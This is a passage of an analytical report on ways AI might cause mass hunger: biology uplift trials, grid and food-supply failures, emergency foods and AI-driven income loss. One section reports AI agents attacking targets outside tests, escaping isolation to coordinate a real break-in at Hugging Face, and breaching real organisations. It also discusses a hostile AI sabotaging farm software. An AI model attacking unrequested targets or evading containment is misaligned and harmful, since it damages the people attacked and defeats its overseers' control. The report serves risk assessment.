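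In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. They argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They estimate, in a passage Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that people can learn many virus-production skills in days and become competent within a few weeks. The trial's results fit poorly with that estimate, because fewer than one in five participants had produced even a harmless virus after eight weeks. But participants had no teacher and spent part of that time working out what to do.

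The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to measure how much this mattered. With colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task because its first step involves no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, and an AI model should be able to help with both.

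Only 29 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials had a plan that could have worked, according to their notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly and only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have had the right plan and failed at the lab work. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method.

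The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be about a third of the AI group, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet group.

This calculation probably exaggerates how much better advice would have helped. People who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or persistent, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. The calculation also covers only the AI group. People with only the internet must have made planning mistakes too, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the groups came from bad advice. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Wrong advice and lack of skill both seem to have held participants back, but lack of skill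 explains less of the failure than the first reading of the trial suggested.

The distinction matters for the next few years because companies can fix wrong advice by releasing a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse on poorly written questions, which novices tend to ask. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

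The newest models still have trouble with decisions that experienced researchers make routinely. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave each AI system the evidence the scientists had at the time and asked it to choose the next step. The best two systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although with a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

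An expert could supply that hint, while a novice probably could not. But the test is small, with one attempt per task, and it counts only the laboratory's actual decision as correct, though another choice might also have worked. It comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and none of its tasks measures whether a novice could produce a virus.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. Hong and colleagues describe previous laboratory studies as either short or limited to ten people or fewer. In one pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a small protein. With so few participants, even a substantial effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

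Active Site plans to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but it is hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with the technology. According to METR, the first trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check how well quicker tests predict real performance. Later trials will be easier to interpret because the first one showed roughly how many novices succeed without AI.

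### What experts gain

People who already know biology may benefit more than novices. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. An expert can catch some of the errors and ask better questions. Righetti attributes most of the current risk to experts with doctorates in laboratory biology.

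The main evidence on experts comes from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report a model's tests and risks. Anthropic ran a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average of those with only the internet, and the difference was statistically significant. Anthropic had reported a similar ratio, 1.97, for an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5.

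Higher scores did not produce plans that would work. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models helped experts work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments, but every protocol contained a critical error that would have made it fail. Plans earn points for each correct part, but a single mistake can make an experiment fail. If a plan's score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, the plan could still have no chance of success or be one correction away from working, and the average score would not show which.

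Anthropic also asked biology experts to use Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack. Human evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, and one noted that the model had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". The models were overconfident and tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. An attacker who relied on such a model could lose months on a hopeless approach, although an expert with a laboratory would eventually see that it was failing.

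Experts' gains from AI seem to have grown since 2024. That year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found no statistically significant effect. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The tasks and scoring differed from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results can't establish a trend. Both companies were also testing their own products, and outsiders cannot easily check the marking because the plans would be dangerous to publish.

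None of these trials tested the experts in a laboratory. METR wants researchers to start piloting ways to study experts now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced scientists most or people unusually skilled at using AI.

### What a determined attacker could do with more time

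Every study so far has measured something easier, shorter or more artificial than a real attempt.

| Type of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices (Hong and colleagues) | How many beginners complete separate, simplified tasks in eight weeks | Whether someone could set up a laboratory and complete the whole process in a year |
| Computer tasks with novices (Zhang and colleagues) | How much better beginners answer hard questions within hours | Whether they could act on the answers |
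| Tests of AI alone (the Virology Capabilities Test and Reilly and colleagues) | What a model knows and how well it chooses | Whether a user would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer |
| Planning trials with experts (Anthropic) | Whether AI improves written plans | Whether the experts would find and correct the remaining errors in a laboratory |

The laboratory trial comes closest to a real attempt, but some of its conditions were harder than an attacker's and others were easier. Participants had 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas someone who worked full-time for six months would have more than 1,000 hours and could ask other people for help. But participants had a stocked laboratory that they did not have to pay for or hide, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would not have these advantages and would also have to make all the stages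 work together. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why finishing a long process is much harder than completing one part of it. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. She concludes that the overall odds stay extremely low even if AI improves some steps.

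Having more time weakens this argument, because a person who fails at a step can often try again. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing any one step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39%. Even with a single attempt at each step, AI that raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 60% would more than triple the overall chance, from 0.8% to 2.8%.

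But real attempts are not independent. Someone who follows the same wrong advice three times will probably fail three times, as some participants who used the wrong pieces of DNA may have done. More time helps people who can work out why they failed, the skill that the Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure in AI models. In the trial, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra hours with a mid-2025 model may not have been enough. A model that reliably found the cause of a failure could make those hours much more useful.

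Researchers can test some, but not all, of this with longer trials and newer models. No public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make a virus or bacterium that causes disease. Developing the components of a biological weapon to find out would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times.

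## How AI could cut off the supply of food

An attack on the food supply would not require laboratory skills. Farms, food factories and shops depend on electricity and computers, so an attacker who kept the power grid down for long enough could cause hunger. Unlike the more familiar hunger caused by poverty, this would also affect people with money, because there would be no food to buy.

Joshua Pearce, a professor at Western University in Canada, works out which parts of the food system would fail, and in what order, if hostile AI agents caused a prolonged power failure. His opinion piece, *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (Økologisk Nu, 2026), first appeared in The Conversation.

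### From a power failure to lower harvests

Many pig and poultry farms rely on electric ventilation, and in hot weather the animals would start to die within hours of losing power. Milk, meat and vegetables would spoil within days without refrigeration. Fuel depots and filling stations use electric pumps, so tractors, harvesters and irrigation generators would stop when farmers ran out of stored fuel, within days to weeks. Grain harvested damp would go mouldy without powered dryers.

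By the next growing season, farmers would also run short of synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make using natural gas and electricity. Pearce says this fertiliser feeds about half the world's population, and expects yields to fall by about 30–50% without it.

He mentions mills, railway signals and electronic payments towards the end of his list, but these would fail on the first day without backup power. A shop with full shelves can't sell much if its tills don't work and its customers have no cash.

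*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) is the best check on the yield figure. It uses maps of yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery to estimate how much each input adds to the yields of four major crops. It then calculates what farmers would harvest if the whole world lost its electricity. Farmers would still have fuel and some leftover fertiliser and pesticide in the first year, but these stocks would be gone after that.

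| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Pearce's figure of 30–50% is therefore about right for a long power failure, but he attributes the loss to nitrogen alone, while the model also removes pesticides, powered irrigation and machinery. The effect of nitrogen varies widely between crops. In the model, going from the heaviest nitrogen use to none cuts wheat yields by up to 45% but makes no significant difference to soybeans, which take nitrogen from the air.

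The two accounts differ most on fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farm machinery keeps running for a year, because the world's diesel stocks (147 million tonnes of oil equivalent) exceed what farming uses in a year (111 million tonnes). Pearce argues that nobody can get at the diesel if the pumps don't work. Generators or hand pumps might solve this for some farms. Where they didn't, the first harvest could be closer to the table's right-hand column than its left.

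Losses could also be larger than the model's estimate. The model leaves out the supply of seed and farmers' lack of experience with older methods, and an earlier estimate based on pre-industrial farming put the loss at 60%. The model is also not a fully independent check, because one of its authors, David Denkenberger, has worked with Pearce on this subject for more than a decade.

### How long the food would last

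Even a 48% fall in yields would not by itself leave the world short of food. About 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animals and another 9% to biofuels and other uses, according to García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*. If people ate all of these crops themselves, they would have about 70% more calories than they get today. Combining this with the model's losses after the first year gives a rough range:

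1.70 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.88

1.70 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.11

People would have between 88% and 111% of today's calories. Under the older estimate of a 60% fall, they would have 68%, which would mean severe hunger even if everyone shared the food equally.

But these world averages assume that food can still be transported, and losses would vary by region. In the model, yields eventually fall by almost 48% in North America and by about 26% in Africa, where farmers use fewer industrial inputs. Yields fall by up to 75% on some of the most productive land in Central Europe.

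Richards (2025) calculates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that the food in the United States could feed its population for 21 to 22 months if all farming stopped in September, just before the main harvests. If farming stopped in December, the food would last almost 70 months. These figures assume strict rationing at 2,100 calories per person per day, with no crops going to animals or fuel. Most other large countries hold much less food per person. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's reserves would last only four to seven months.

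Richards also assumes that roads, mills and power stations still work, which would not hold in a grid failure. Much of the American reserve is grain and soybeans in bulk storage, far from most of the people who would need it. The table compares each failure with the food people could fall back on. Its figure for shops and homes is rough because households vary so much.

| What fails | How soon | What people could still eat |
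|---|---|---|
| Ventilation for pigs and poultry | Hours, in hot weather | Nearly everything else |
| Refrigeration | Days | Dry and tinned food in shops and homes, for days to a few weeks |
| Fuel for lorries and tractors | Days to weeks | National grain stocks, for months, if anyone can move and mill them |
| Fertiliser | The next growing season | Whatever remains of those stocks, and smaller harvests |

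Hunger would therefore start when deliveries had stopped and people had run out of food at home, probably within weeks and long before a poor harvest. In the first months, emergency fuel for lorries and mills would save more lives than fertiliser.

### What AI agents have done to computer networks

All of this depends on AI being able to bring down a power grid, or help someone else do it. The evidence so far is about ordinary computer networks.

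On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran Astra without OpenAI's filters for blocking cyber misuse. A simulation can't show how the model would fare against a company whose staff notice an intruder and start disconnecting machines.

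Real break-ins provide some evidence on that. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

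These incidents show that AI agents can get past the defences of real organisations, and that the agents' developers may not notice for days or months. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. An attacker who directed such agents at a power company might achieve more, though the company could also use AI to defend itself.

To keep a grid down for months, an attacker who has breached a network would still have to get from office computers to the systems that control electricity, do this at many companies at about the same time, and cause damage that engineers could not quickly undo. Engineers can usually restart equipment that an attacker has only switched off. The outages that last for years in disaster research involve broken hardware, above all large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and take 12 to 24 months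 to deliver. Moersdorf and colleagues give that delivery time when they discuss nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which can wreck equipment across a continent. They describe cyberattacks on power systems so far as "relatively limited in scope". The analyses that Pearce relies on, from the Council on Foreign Relations and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, deal with what attackers could achieve in theory.

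### How quickly supply came back after past attacks

People have attacked power grids and food companies before, without help from today's AI. Supply came back within hours or weeks.

| Attack | What stopped | For how long | How supply recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Staff went to substations and restored power by hand |
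| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city's electricity | About an hour | Staff switched to manual control |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | A major fuel pipeline to the East Coast | Five days | The company restarted the pipeline, and filling stations slowly restocked |
| JBS, a meat company, May and June 2021 | Plants in North America and Australia | About four days | The company restored its systems from backups |
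| United Natural Foods, a North American grocery distributor, June 2025 | Many deliveries to shops | About three weeks | Staff used manual workarounds while the company rebuilt its systems |

The attack on the grocery distributor caused the longest disruption, although it damaged no machinery. A distributor has to know what is in each warehouse and which shop ordered it, and tracking this on paper is slow. Some shops had gaps on their shelves, but other suppliers were still working and customers could buy food elsewhere.

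This record is only a partial guide to a deliberate attempt to starve people. Each attacker hit one company or a few, and everyone needed for repairs still had electricity, fuel and telephones. Criminals who want a ransom also have a reason to let their victims recover. The Ukrainian companies could restore power using manual switches, but operators of more automated grids might take longer.

### What would have to go wrong for mass hunger

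A power failure could cause hunger on a catastrophic scale only if three conditions held. It would have to hit so many places at once that neighbouring areas could not make up the shortage. Something would have to block repairs for longer than the food in homes lasted. And the affected places would have to receive little or no food from outside.

Puerto Rico met only some of these conditions in 2017. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than expected died in the following months. There was no famine, because ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel and generators from places that still had power.

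Outside supply can also fail for political reasons, so an attack on one continent could cause hunger on another. A few large exporters, such as the United States, dominate the world's food trade. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that if one of them suffered a long grid failure, other governments might ban exports to protect their own people, and countries that depend on imports could go short while the world as a whole still had enough.

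Modelling of nuclear winter gives an idea of how much food trade matters. A study cited by García Martínez and colleagues estimated that in a severe nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years, famine would affect 32–85% of the world's population if food trade stopped completely, even with several emergency foods in production. These percentages do not apply to a power failure, which would not block sunlight, but many countries would depend on trade in both cases.

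Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the three conditions are to occur together. García Martínez and colleagues list cyberattacks, pandemics, solar storms and nuclear explosions as possible causes of a worldwide loss of infrastructure, and say the likelihood of each is uncertain. No AI test or incident so far has come close to meeting even the first condition. But the rapid improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a reason not to assume this will still be true in 2030.

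### Dependence on software that AI writes

The economist Noah Smith worries that AI could cut off the food supply even if the power stayed on. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he points out that nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries now runs on software. People wrote most of that software, but he expects AI to write all of it before long. An AI system that turned against people could then stop the machines, and there might not be enough human programmers left to fix them.

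Smith cites a randomised trial by Anthropic as evidence that people are losing these skills. Programmers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who learned it without AI. The trial measured what people remembered minutes after one task, so it is weak evidence that a country could run out of competent programmers. Smith places that shortage about ten years in the future, well after 2030.

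He also writes that the whole human population would begin to starve within a few weeks of the machines stopping. That seems too fast for farm machinery, because a tractor that fails in January may not matter until spring, and the world has several months of food in storage. That timeline is more plausible for food factories, which run every day.

Smith's own answer to the argument is that no company has a monopoly on AI, so if one system sabotaged the machines, people could probably use a rival system to repair them. The repair would fail only if all the systems worked together or the sabotaging system locked everyone else out. He therefore ranks the danger below bioterrorism.

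A simple mistake could also disrupt many farms at once, because they may come to rely on the same program. In AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022), Asaf Tzachor, then at the University of Cambridge, warned that hardly anyone had asked about the risks of quickly introducing AI into farming. He and his colleagues wanted developers to test these systems for accidental failures as well as cyberattacks. Such testing takes little effort and makes sense whether or not AI ever turns hostile.

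### A pandemic that keeps workers at home

A pandemic could cut off the food supply without any attack on computers. Power stations, waterworks and food depots need people to run and maintain them. If a disease were deadly enough, many of these workers would die, fall ill or be too frightened to come in. Without maintenance the grid would eventually fail, and the sequence Pearce describes would begin.

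This would link the biological risk from AI to the food supply, but only if the disease were exceptionally severe. Moersdorf and colleagues say it would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19, which has killed about 7 million people by official counts. The typical epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million. Most of the epidemics he considers would therefore be catastrophes but would not come close to shutting down the grid. Only the most extreme might.

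Such a pandemic would be worse than a cyberattack in one respect, because the people who normally make repairs would be staying at home. But the equipment would be intact, and governments would probably have some warning while the disease spread. Protective gear and early vaccines for a fairly small number of essential workers could keep the power on.

### Emergency foods

Pearce does not think everyone would have to starve. In 2014 he and Denkenberger published a book arguing that people could produce enough food to survive a global catastrophe. Researchers have since studied many "resilient foods", which people could produce quickly and in large quantities when normal farming fails. Many of these researchers work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that Denkenberger helped to found.

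Most of this research concerns disasters that block sunlight and leave industry intact. A grid failure would disable industry but not block sunlight, so some of the most productive options would be useless.

| Source of food | How much it could supply | How soon | Would it work without the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops now used for animal feed and fuel | About 70% more calories for people, at normal yields | Almost at once | Yes, if people can move and mill the grain |
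| Seaweed | The equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs | Within a year | Partly, since farms are simple but need a lot of rope and a way to dry the crop |
| Protein from leaves | Food for 4 to 18 million people in Nigeria alone | Unknown | Yes, on a small scale |
| Sugar from wood | About half of US calorie needs | After about six months | No |
| Bacteria that feed on natural gas | In principle, all of the world's protein | 2.5 to 4.5 years | No |

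The first option is by far the most important in a grid failure, because the food already exists. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people. Farmers would have to slaughter many of their animals and stop breeding more, and little of the meat would keep without refrigeration. Pearce also suggests growing food in gardens, fishing from sailing boats, and planting more beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil.

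The figure for seaweed is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a model of the oceans after a nuclear war, and because seaweed contains so much iodine that people can eat only a limited amount. People can make leaf protein with simple equipment, but it is bitter and takes a lot of labour, and researchers have not yet established which leaves are safe.

If industry survived, it could make food from natural gas. Some bacteria grow on methane, the gas's main component, and companies already dry them to make animal feed. Richards calculates that feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16% of the country's gas and 6% of its electricity. It would also need more than 700 large factories, at a cost of about $530 billion. The bacteria do not provide a complete diet, so people would still need other foods or supplements.

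Time would be the main difficulty. Building one of these factories normally takes 42 to 50 months. Richards estimates that in an emergency it might take 29 months, or 22 if the builders had built similar factories before. American food stocks would last about 22 months after a disaster in September. Extra fishing and sugar from wood could stretch this to about 26 months, which would still leave a three-month gap if the builders were inexperienced. Richards also doubts that hundreds of factories could all be built at the fastest speed.

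The gap is much wider for the world as a whole. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that it would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet everyone's protein needs, while world food reserves would last about half a year. Governments would need to build some of the factories before a disaster, hold larger reserves or keep much of normal farming going.

Nobody has tried most of these measures at the necessary speed. García Martínez and colleagues call for trials of how fast farmers can switch to unfamiliar crops, slaughterhouses can expand and coastal communities can set up seaweed farms. They also want countries to plan for a temporary return to simpler farming, water and energy systems after a loss of infrastructure. Cuba is a partial example, because it lost much of its imported fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet Union collapsed, but the researchers caution that no past case matches what such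 plans would have to cover. They also do not know whether people would keep cooperating after a shock this large, and every estimate of what emergency foods could supply depends on that.

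## How AI could leave people unable to buy food

People can also go hungry when the shops are full, because they cannot afford the food. AI could contribute to this kind of hunger without damaging farms or power stations, if it took away the incomes of people who buy their food and nobody made up the loss.

### Sen's theory of entitlement

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explains starvation through the ways people acquire food. They can grow it, buy it with wages or money from selling something, or receive it from relatives or the state. The food a person can obtain in these ways is their food entitlement. People starve when their entitlement is too small, and a national food shortage is only one possible cause.

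A person's entitlement depends on whether they can find work and at what wage, what they can produce or sell, what food costs, and what they receive in benefits and pay in tax. Any of these can get worse while the total amount of food stays the same. For instance, wages may rise more slowly than prices, or another group may become richer and buy more food, which raises the price for everyone.

Two equally poor people can fare very differently when food prices rise. Sen compares a farm labourer who earns a money wage with a share-cropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. If the price of rice doubles, the labourer's wage buys half as much rice, but the share-cropper can still eat their share of the harvest. Barbers, rickshaw-pullers and weavers face the same risk as the labourer. A fall in wages caused by AI would likewise threaten people who buy their food more than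 people who grow it.

Sen also uses the theory to explain why rich countries do not have famines. Many people there are out of work for long periods and own little they could sell. He argues that without social security, Britain and America would have widespread starvation.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

Sen's best-known example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India. It killed two to three million people, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, though other estimates run from 800,000 to 3.8 million. Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his explanation, as summarised in the critical account *Professor Sen's version*, wartime inflation changed who could buy the food. Some groups earned more and ate more, which left too little for the rest.

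The main objection is that Sen understated the shortage. *The Bengal Famine* describes a cyclone that struck West Bengal on 16 October 1942, flooding farmland and killing 14,500 people and 190,000 cattle. Fungal disease and root rot then damaged the wet crops even more than the flood had. After the poor winter harvest, rural prices doubled within a month, and by March 1943 there was hunger throughout Bengal. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, accuses Sen of systematically misrepresenting the evidence.

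Sen's comparison with 1941 leaves room for doubt. If 1941 was also a poor year and people survived it by eating stored grain, they would have had less left for 1943. But his theory also applies when food is scarce. Sen accepts that a shortage can cause starvation by raising prices, and the theory helps explain who starves. He also applied it to famines in Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh in the 1970s.

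The disagreement affects how much we can learn about AI from the Bengal famine. If Sen is right, a loss of purchasing power can kill millions of people even when there is enough food. If his critics are right, the famine is evidence only that a shortage kills the people who can't afford the higher prices. AI that lowered wages would not ruin any crops, so in the critics' view it might cause a famine only when combined with a bad harvest or a war.

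### From a lost wage to a smaller meal

To cause hunger in this way, AI would first have to reduce the incomes of people with little to spare, by lowering their pay or replacing them faster than they can find other work. A well-paid programmer who loses a job may have to move to a cheaper home but will probably not go hungry.

Food prices would then have to fall by less than incomes, if they fell at all. People with less money buy less, which normally pushes prices down. But many countries import their food, and lower wages in one of them would barely affect the world price of wheat. Prices could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the war that broke out in the Middle East in February 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and made fertiliser and energy more expensive.

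Public support would also have to fall short, because the government lacked either the money or a way to deliver it. Support can grow quickly where a system already exists. In Lebanon, a cash programme expanded from 35,000 households to more than 140,000 and can reach some of them within four days of a crisis, according to allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026). Many countries now have less money for such support because debt and expensive imports have strained their budgets.

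Even then, a household would eat less only after it had spent its savings, sold what it could, borrowed what it could and cut its other spending. Poor households reach this point much sooner.

Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 50 of it on food. Its income then falls by 30%, to 70, and food prices rise by 20%. If it still spends half its income on food, it has 35 to spend, which buys as much as 29 did before (35 ÷ 1.2), so it gets 42% less food.

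Most families would try to protect their meals by cutting other things. The table shows how far this could get them.

| Share of the reduced income spent on food | Left for everything else (previously 50) | Food bought, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 42% less |
| 60% | 28 | 30% less |
| 70% | 21 | 18% less |
| 86% | 10 | The same |

To keep its old diet, the household would have to cut its spending on rent, fuel, medicine and everything else by 80%.

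A household that earns 1,000 and spends 100 on food would, after the same changes, earn 700 and need 120 for its old diet, or 17% of its reduced income. It would still have 580 for everything else. The lost income would hurt, but the household would not have to eat less.

A family that buys 42% less food may cut its calories by less than 42%, because it can give up the most expensive foods first. Meat and other animal products, fruit and vegetables make up most of the cost of a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's (2026) summary of the latest annual hunger report by five UN agencies. Starchy foods such as rice and bread cost relatively little. Switching to them harms the family's health but keeps it from starving. The poorest families already live mainly on starchy foods and have nothing cheaper to switch to. About 2.7 billion people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, including two-thirds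 of the population of Africa.

### Whether AI is already reducing incomes

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI language models could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

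The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and basic pay had not changed in the same way. For most of those affected, AI may have meant a longer search for a first job or a different career, which threatens their ability to buy food much less than suddenly losing a family's main wage would.

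In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs at a faster rate. A long job search can use up a household's savings.

It is unclear how much of this AI has caused. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a likelier explanation. He told OPB that the decline in junior hiring seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT's release (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for education, and it was larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators rather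 than estimates of AI's effect.

Studies of unemployment are less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026. New graduates also had not fallen significantly behind older graduates or young people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger rise among graduates, because they are more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

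These findings are compatible with a decline in some occupations. Young people who cannot get work as programmers may take other jobs, so employment in programming can fall without much change in graduate unemployment. Those jobs may pay less, which unemployment figures would not show.

The US labour market as a whole shows little sign of a shock large enough to cause hunger. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4% in November 2026. About 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefits in one week, the lowest number since 1969, although the Thanksgiving holiday probably reduced it slightly. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts that they announced in the first eleven months of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), which is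 fewer than the number of first claims in that one week. The count of announced cuts leaves out jobs that employers never filled, which may be where AI has had most of its effect so far.

American pay has slowly been losing value. Wages were growing at about 3% a year in November, while inflation had been 3.5–4%. At those rates, a worker loses up to about 1% of purchasing power in a year, compared with 30% of income in the household example. Higher energy prices and tariffs are more obvious causes than AI.

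None of these studies covers the countries where losing a job is most likely to lead to hunger. India and the Philippines, for example, employ many people in call centres and software companies that serve customers abroad. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of young Americans has notably declined in occupations such as customer service and software development. If foreign clients replaced these services with AI, the workers would lose their wages, and the drivers, cooks and shopkeepers who depend on their spending might lose theirs. But AI could also make the workers more productive and win them more business. American payroll records cannot show which effect is larger, so researchers would need data on hiring, pay and export contracts from the countries themselves.

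### How many people are hungry now

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) put the number of people facing acute hunger at 318 million in its outlook for 2026. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, by UN agencies and their partners, gives 266 million for 2025. The two figures come from different analyses, so the lower one does not mean hunger has fallen.

Acute food insecurity means a lack of food severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods now. In less severe cases, a family may have to sell essential possessions to buy food. Famine is much rarer. Analysts use the term for a place where extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition and deaths are all widespread. The table gives estimates for 2025. Some come from the food crises report, as cited in the Food Security Portal's *Recurring shocks and persistent structural vulnerabilities are making food crises more protracted* (2026).

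| Measure | People affected | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic hunger | 645 million | They regularly get too little food for a healthy, active life |
| Acute food insecurity | 266 million in 47 countries | Lack of food threatens their lives or livelihoods now |
| Emergency phase | 39 million in 32 countries | The second most severe phase of acute food insecurity |
| Catastrophe phase | 1.4 million in six countries or territories | The most severe phase, with an extreme lack of food |

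Only about one in 190 acutely hungry people were in the most severe phase, but the number in that phase had risen more than ninefold since 2016. Analysts confirmed famine in Sudan and parts of the Gaza Strip in 2025.

Chronic and acute hunger can move in opposite directions. The share of the world's population that is chronically hungry fell for the third year running in 2025, to 7.8%. But the share of people facing acute food insecurity in the countries that the food crises report covers has almost doubled since 2016.

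Conflict is the largest cause of acute hunger. It was the main cause in 19 countries with 147 million acutely hungry people. Extreme weather was the main cause in 16 countries with 88 million, and economic shocks were the main cause in 12 countries with 30 million. An AI-driven loss of income would count as an economic shock.

Aid has fallen while needs have stayed high. WFP's draft plan for 2027 to 2029 reports that humanitarian aid from donor governments shrank by 35.8% in 2025. Aid for food in crisis areas was 59% lower than in 2022. WFP expects to receive about $6.3 billion a year until 2029, roughly half of the $12.15 billion it says it needs for 2027. Even with full funding, it plans to help only 91 million people that year, down from 103 million in 2026.

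### What would make AI a leading cause by 2030

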